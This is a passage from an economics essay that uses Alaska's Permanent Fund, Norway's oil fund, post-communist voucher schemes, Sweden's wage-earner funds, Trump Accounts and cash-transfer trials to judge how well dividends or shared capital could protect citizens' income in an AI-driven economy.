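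The government also has to want to collect the money for its citizens. Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power after their work loses its value, because AI may give many people the ability to cause destruction, which is also a source of power. A reader commented on their essay that biological weapons mostly threaten people and would do little to a state that runs on machines. The reader added that if the threat did work, a state would have a reason to keep fewer people around. The reply is convincing, and it leaves elections and courts as the more promising protection. Both are easier to use before machines own much wealth. Permits, for example, can only restrict chips and robots that nobody has built yet.

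## What existing funds and dividends show

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982, and its courts, voters and legislators have all had chances to protect the payment. Several countries have also tried giving their citizens shares or cash. These programs were not designed for wealth owned by machines, but they show how long such promises tend to last.

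### Alaska's oil money

When oil began to flow from Alaska's North Slope in the 1970s, legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, explain that residents wanted to restrain their politicians and save something for later generations. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund. Legislators can't spend the principal of the fund, which invests in shares, bonds, property and private companies. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), the fund was worth $86.3 billion in February 2026 and had paid out $51.4 billion since 1977.

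The fund's income goes into a second account, the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. State law limits the yearly withdrawal to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, the withdrawal makes up more than 66 per cent of the state's general revenue. The dividend comes out of the same money, so it competes with schools and police for funding in a state that has no income tax.

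Since 2016, Alaska has paid residents smaller dividends than its formula calls for. The formula, which dates from the 1980s, gives residents roughly half of the fund's average yearly income. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money and cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature didn't have to follow the formula. Lawmakers have set the dividend in budget negotiations ever since.

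KYUK's *Permanent Fund Dividend and one-time bonus confirmed at $1,702* (2024) describes one of those negotiations. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed paying about $3,500 under the old formula. Lawmakers refused because it would have left a deficit of about $1 billion. They gave residents a quarter of the withdrawal, or $1,404 each, and added a bonus from surplus oil revenue. Paying out the whole withdrawal would have given each person about $5,600. In 2025 the dividend fell to $1,000, which Fortune (2025) called one of the lowest in 20 years. The state House voted for $1,500 in April 2026 (KMXT, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026), but the final amount was $1,200, including $200 towards energy costs (Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

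Voters have tried to protect the fund's earnings and their dividends. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent opposed using any of the earnings to balance the state budget, even what was left after paying dividends. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators began using the earnings for the budget that same year. Alaskans who like the dividend often value their schools too, and few want an income tax, so voters aren't united against a politician who cuts the dividend.

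Alaska's constitution has kept the principal safe for fifty years, but it doesn't guarantee that residents receive any of the income. The fund's trustees want to merge the two accounts and extend constitutional protection to 95 per cent of the fund. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation says legislators would still decide how to divide the money withdrawn. A public fund that held shares in AI companies could have the same weakness, protecting its assets without guaranteeing a dividend.

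### Did Alaskans stop working?

Every Alaskan qualifies for the dividend after a year in the state, so Jones and Marinescu couldn't compare those who got it with neighbours who didn't. Instead, they built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They chose the weights to match the real Alaska before 1982 in employment, age, education and industry. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the dividend's effect.

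Between 1982 and 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state, which is effectively no difference. The share working part-time was 1.8 points, or 17 per cent, higher, and most of that increase was among married women. To check whether chance could explain these gaps, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times with other states and other starting years. About 94 per cent of these placebo tests produced a bigger gap in employment than Alaska's, but only 2 per cent produced a bigger gap in part-time work.

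Studies of lottery winners imply that the dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think recipients' spending created enough local jobs to offset this. They may be right, but the margin of error on their employment estimate runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so the full 1.7-point fall, with no new jobs, is also possible. Their result does rule out a mass exit from work in response to a payment averaging about $3,900 per family, but it doesn't show what people would do with a dividend large enough to live on.

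### Why Norway pays the government

Norway's oil fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026). That is about 4 million kroner for each of the country's 5.6 million people, but none of them receives a dividend from it. The people own the fund through their government and parliament, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). Withdrawals go into the national budget.

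Under a rule from 2001, governments aim to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, averaged over good and bad years. They first estimated this return at 4 per cent and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. At 3 per cent, the fund can supply about 680 billion kroner a year, or 120,000 per person. The rule is a political guideline, and governments have spent more than it allows in recessions.

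Norway's fund invests only abroad, and parliament decides each year how much to bring back, because spending so much oil money at home would have pushed up wages and the currency and driven other exporters out of business. Passing the money through the budget also lets the government give more to people who need more, such as the sick and the old, while a dividend gives everyone the same amount.

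The money came mainly from Norway's tax on oil profits, now 78 per cent, and from the state's own stakes in oil fields. Companies have kept drilling, partly because they can deduct their investments. This is encouraging for Korinek and Lockwood's proposal to tax rents at very high rates. But unlike an oil field, a data centre can be built almost anywhere.

Other countries would struggle to build a fund on this scale from ordinary savings. At ten kroner to the dollar, matching Norway's fund per person for 340 million Americans would take nearly $140 trillion, most of the present net worth of American households. Either AI would have to create much of that wealth, or the government would have to take it from its current owners.

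### Vouchers in Prague and Moscow

After communism collapsed, several governments gave state companies away to their citizens. In Czechoslovakia, adults could buy a book of vouchers for about a week's wages and exchange them for shares. Most people took part in the first round, in 1992. They had no way of judging hundreds of companies, so they placed about 70 per cent of their voucher points with investment funds. One promoter, Viktor Kožený, promised to pay people ten times their money after a year and a day.

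Control became concentrated within a few years. In the Czech Republic, the largest shareholder held about two fifths of the average voucher company by 1996, and about half by 1999. Some fund managers also sold company assets cheaply to firms they owned, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. Kožený moved his funds' assets abroad, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

From October 1992, Russia gave each of its 148 million citizens a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could sell immediately. Inflation was very high, and many people needed cash. For much of 1993 a voucher sold for under $10, so all the vouchers together were worth less than $1.5 billion. Workers and managers could also buy shares in their own companies on favourable terms. By 1994 they held about two thirds of the average privatised firm, and managers then bought out many of the workers.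 By 2003, according to the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky, 22 business groups controlled about two fifths of the industry they surveyed.

Russia's experience supports banning people from selling shares they receive as universal basic capital (UBC), but less strongly than those figures suggest. The most famous fortunes came largely from a separate scheme in 1995, when the government auctioned stakes in oil and metal companies to a few well-connected banks. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented those auctions.

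A ban on sales wouldn't have protected the Czechs either. Many of them never sold their fund shares, but the managers controlled the companies and took the benefit. A UBC scheme that relied only on a ban on sales could fail in the same way. It would need courts that protect small shareholders before it handed out the shares.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

In 1975 the Swedish trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed moving the ownership of large companies to their workers as a group. Each year a company would issue new shares worth 20 per cent of its profits to funds that the unions ran. The funds would never sell them. If profits were 10 per cent of a company's value, the old owners' stake would shrink by about 2 per cent a year, and the funds would own half after

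ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 35 years.

The plan took no cash out of companies, so it wouldn't have directly reduced investment. But owners would eventually have lost control, so they campaigned hard against it. In October 1983 about 75,000 people marched through Stockholm in protest. Parliament passed a much weaker law that December. It set up five funds, financed them with a payroll charge and a tax on high profits, and limited each to 8 per cent of a company's votes.

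A centre-right government closed the funds after winning the 1991 election and gave much of the money to research foundations. The Social Democrats, who had created the funds, returned to power in 1994 and didn't bring them back.

The source of the money probably mattered more than the fact that no Swede had a share or a payment to lose. Norwegians don't receive individual payments either, but their fund has broad support. Norway taxed a new industry from the beginning, while Sweden tried to take partial ownership of existing companies from organised owners. Mark Garman's plan to make large firms hand over shares is closer to the Swedish case. It might be easier to enact for companies that are still small, before their owners have much to lose.

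### Accounts for American children

A US tax law of July 2025 created an investment account for children called the Trump Account. The Treasury contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and employers and charities can also contribute. At the launch, Senator Ted Cruz said every child would become "an owner of the biggest producers in our country", according to the White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026). Until the year the child turns 18, the account can hold only certain low-cost index funds. Withdrawals before then are barred except in rare cases such as death, according to PLANSPONSOR. After that, the account works mostly like an ordinary retirement account, so the owner can cash it in, often with a tax penalty.

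The launch of Trump Accounts is a good test of whether people claim assets they have to ask for. By autumn 2026 only about 7 million of 73 million eligible children had signed up, according to Scripps News' *Your child may already have a Trump Account*. BDO's *IRS Issues Proposed Regulations on New Children's Savings Accounts* reports that the tax authority had said in March that existing law didn't allow automatic enrolment. The Treasury reversed that position with a temporary regulation, and by 7 October there were nearly 70 million accounts.

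Many Trump Accounts are empty. *Nearly 70 Million Children Now Have Trump Accounts* (Victoria, 2026) cites a tax-authority release of 29 October that counted 27 million accounts with money in them. Parents still have to file a form to get the $1,000 payment, because the law doesn't let the Treasury request it for them. *Nearly 70 Million Children Now Have A Trump Account* (RTTNews, 2026) lists $1.3 billion of these payments by early October, enough for 1.3 million children. About 6 million babies had been born in the United States since the start of 2025, so only about a fifth had received the money.

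By 24 November, friends and family had put more than $1 billion into Trump Accounts, and the programme claimed a total of over $9 billion. *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that the total includes promised money and has no breakdown.

Trump Accounts may widen inequality. If shares return 7 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. A family that also adds $5,000 a year would have about $173,000, roughly fifty times as much. InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) reported concerns that poorer families were falling behind. The White House responds that 80 per cent of the accounts belong to families earning under $200,000, but that group includes most American families.

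The idea has support from both parties. The Pulse of NH's *Trump announces ‘historic’ enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* quotes praise from two Democratic governors and mentions a similar Democratic bill from 2023. But children born after 2028 won't receive the $1,000 payments unless Congress renews them.

### A thousand dollars a month

Cash trials give people money without making them owners. The largest recent American trial, by the non-profit OpenResearch, ran from November 2020 to October 2023 in parts of Texas and Illinois. Researchers chose 1,000 low-income people at random to receive $1,000 a month, while another 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households earned about $29,900 a year on average.

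Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the larger payment made people work somewhat less. In the paper's September 2025 revision, recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year compared with the control group. The share in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and didn't find better jobs. They reported feeling better in the first year, but not in the second or third.

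They also spent at least $300 more a month. After correcting for spending that surveys miss, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 56 to 74 cents of each extra dollar went on goods and services. Vivalt and colleagues found that household earnings fell by 29 cents per dollar. Together, the added spending and lower earnings account for nearly all of the money. Recipients' savings rose slightly, but so did their debts, and their net worth barely changed. Three years of cash improved their lives but didn't give them a lasting claim on anything, which is the main argument for giving people capital as well.

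Other American trials seem to show conflicting effects on work. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 trials since 2017. In the 30 randomised trials with published results, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest it fell by 3.2. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), by the Economic Security Project, reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes it reviewed. The organisation campaigns for cash payments, and its review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. The large trials deserve more weight, because in a small one a few people finding or losing jobs can change the result. Most of the trials took place during the pandemic or soon after it.

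All of these recipients knew that the money would stop. In a trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly tested whether that matters by promising some villages a small monthly payment for two years and others the same payment for twelve. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues compared the two groups after about two years, when both had received the same amount, and found that people with the longer promise had started more businesses. Neither group worked less overall. Rural Kenya is very different from Texas, but the comparison suggests that people treat a payment more like wealth when they trust it to continue, and that short trials can't fully show what a permanent payment would do.

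### Who can take it away

| Claim | Who can change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Principal of Alaska's fund | Two thirds of each house, then the voters | Intact since 1976 |
| Alaska's dividend | A majority of legislators, or the governor by veto | Below the old formula every year since 2016 |
| Norway's fund | A majority in parliament | A stricter spending rule in 2017 |
| Sweden's wage-earner funds | A majority in parliament | Closed within a decade |
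| Britain's Child Trust Funds | A majority in parliament | No new accounts for children born since 2011, but existing ones kept |
| Hungary's private pension accounts | A majority in parliament | The state took over nearly all of them in 2011 |
| Ontario's basic income trial | The provincial government | Cancelled in 2018, about a year into a promised three |

Governments find it easier to stop future payments than to take back what people already hold in their own names. Britain closed its scheme to new babies without touching the older children's money. In Ontario, about 4,000 people lost a payment they had planned around, and a court declined to intervene because spending decisions belong to the government. But an account in your own name isn't completely safe. Hungary's government told savers to move their private pensions to the state or stop earning a state pension, and about 97 per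 cent moved them.

People also seem to defend payments they already get more firmly than they support new ones. In 2016, 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposed basic income. That is a reason to start a dividend early, even a small one, though Alaska's experience suggests that voters may protect a dividend from abolition better than from cuts.

Alaska's government also comes closer than most to not needing its residents' taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* warned that such a government might stop serving people. Alaska still spends most of the fund's money on public services, which is mildly reassuring. But Alaskans vote, the oil industry needs workers, and federal courts would stop the state from ignoring its residents' rights. None of these funds has operated in an economy that could run without human work, so we don't know how much of the protection came from people's votes and how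 much from the need for their work.

The companies whose shares these funds own are also run by people, who pay dividends for the legal and personal reasons described earlier. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, which is enough to make Norway rich but far too little to force a company run by software to pay a dividend. The fund could sell its shares instead, but only if buyers still believed that shareholders would eventually be paid.
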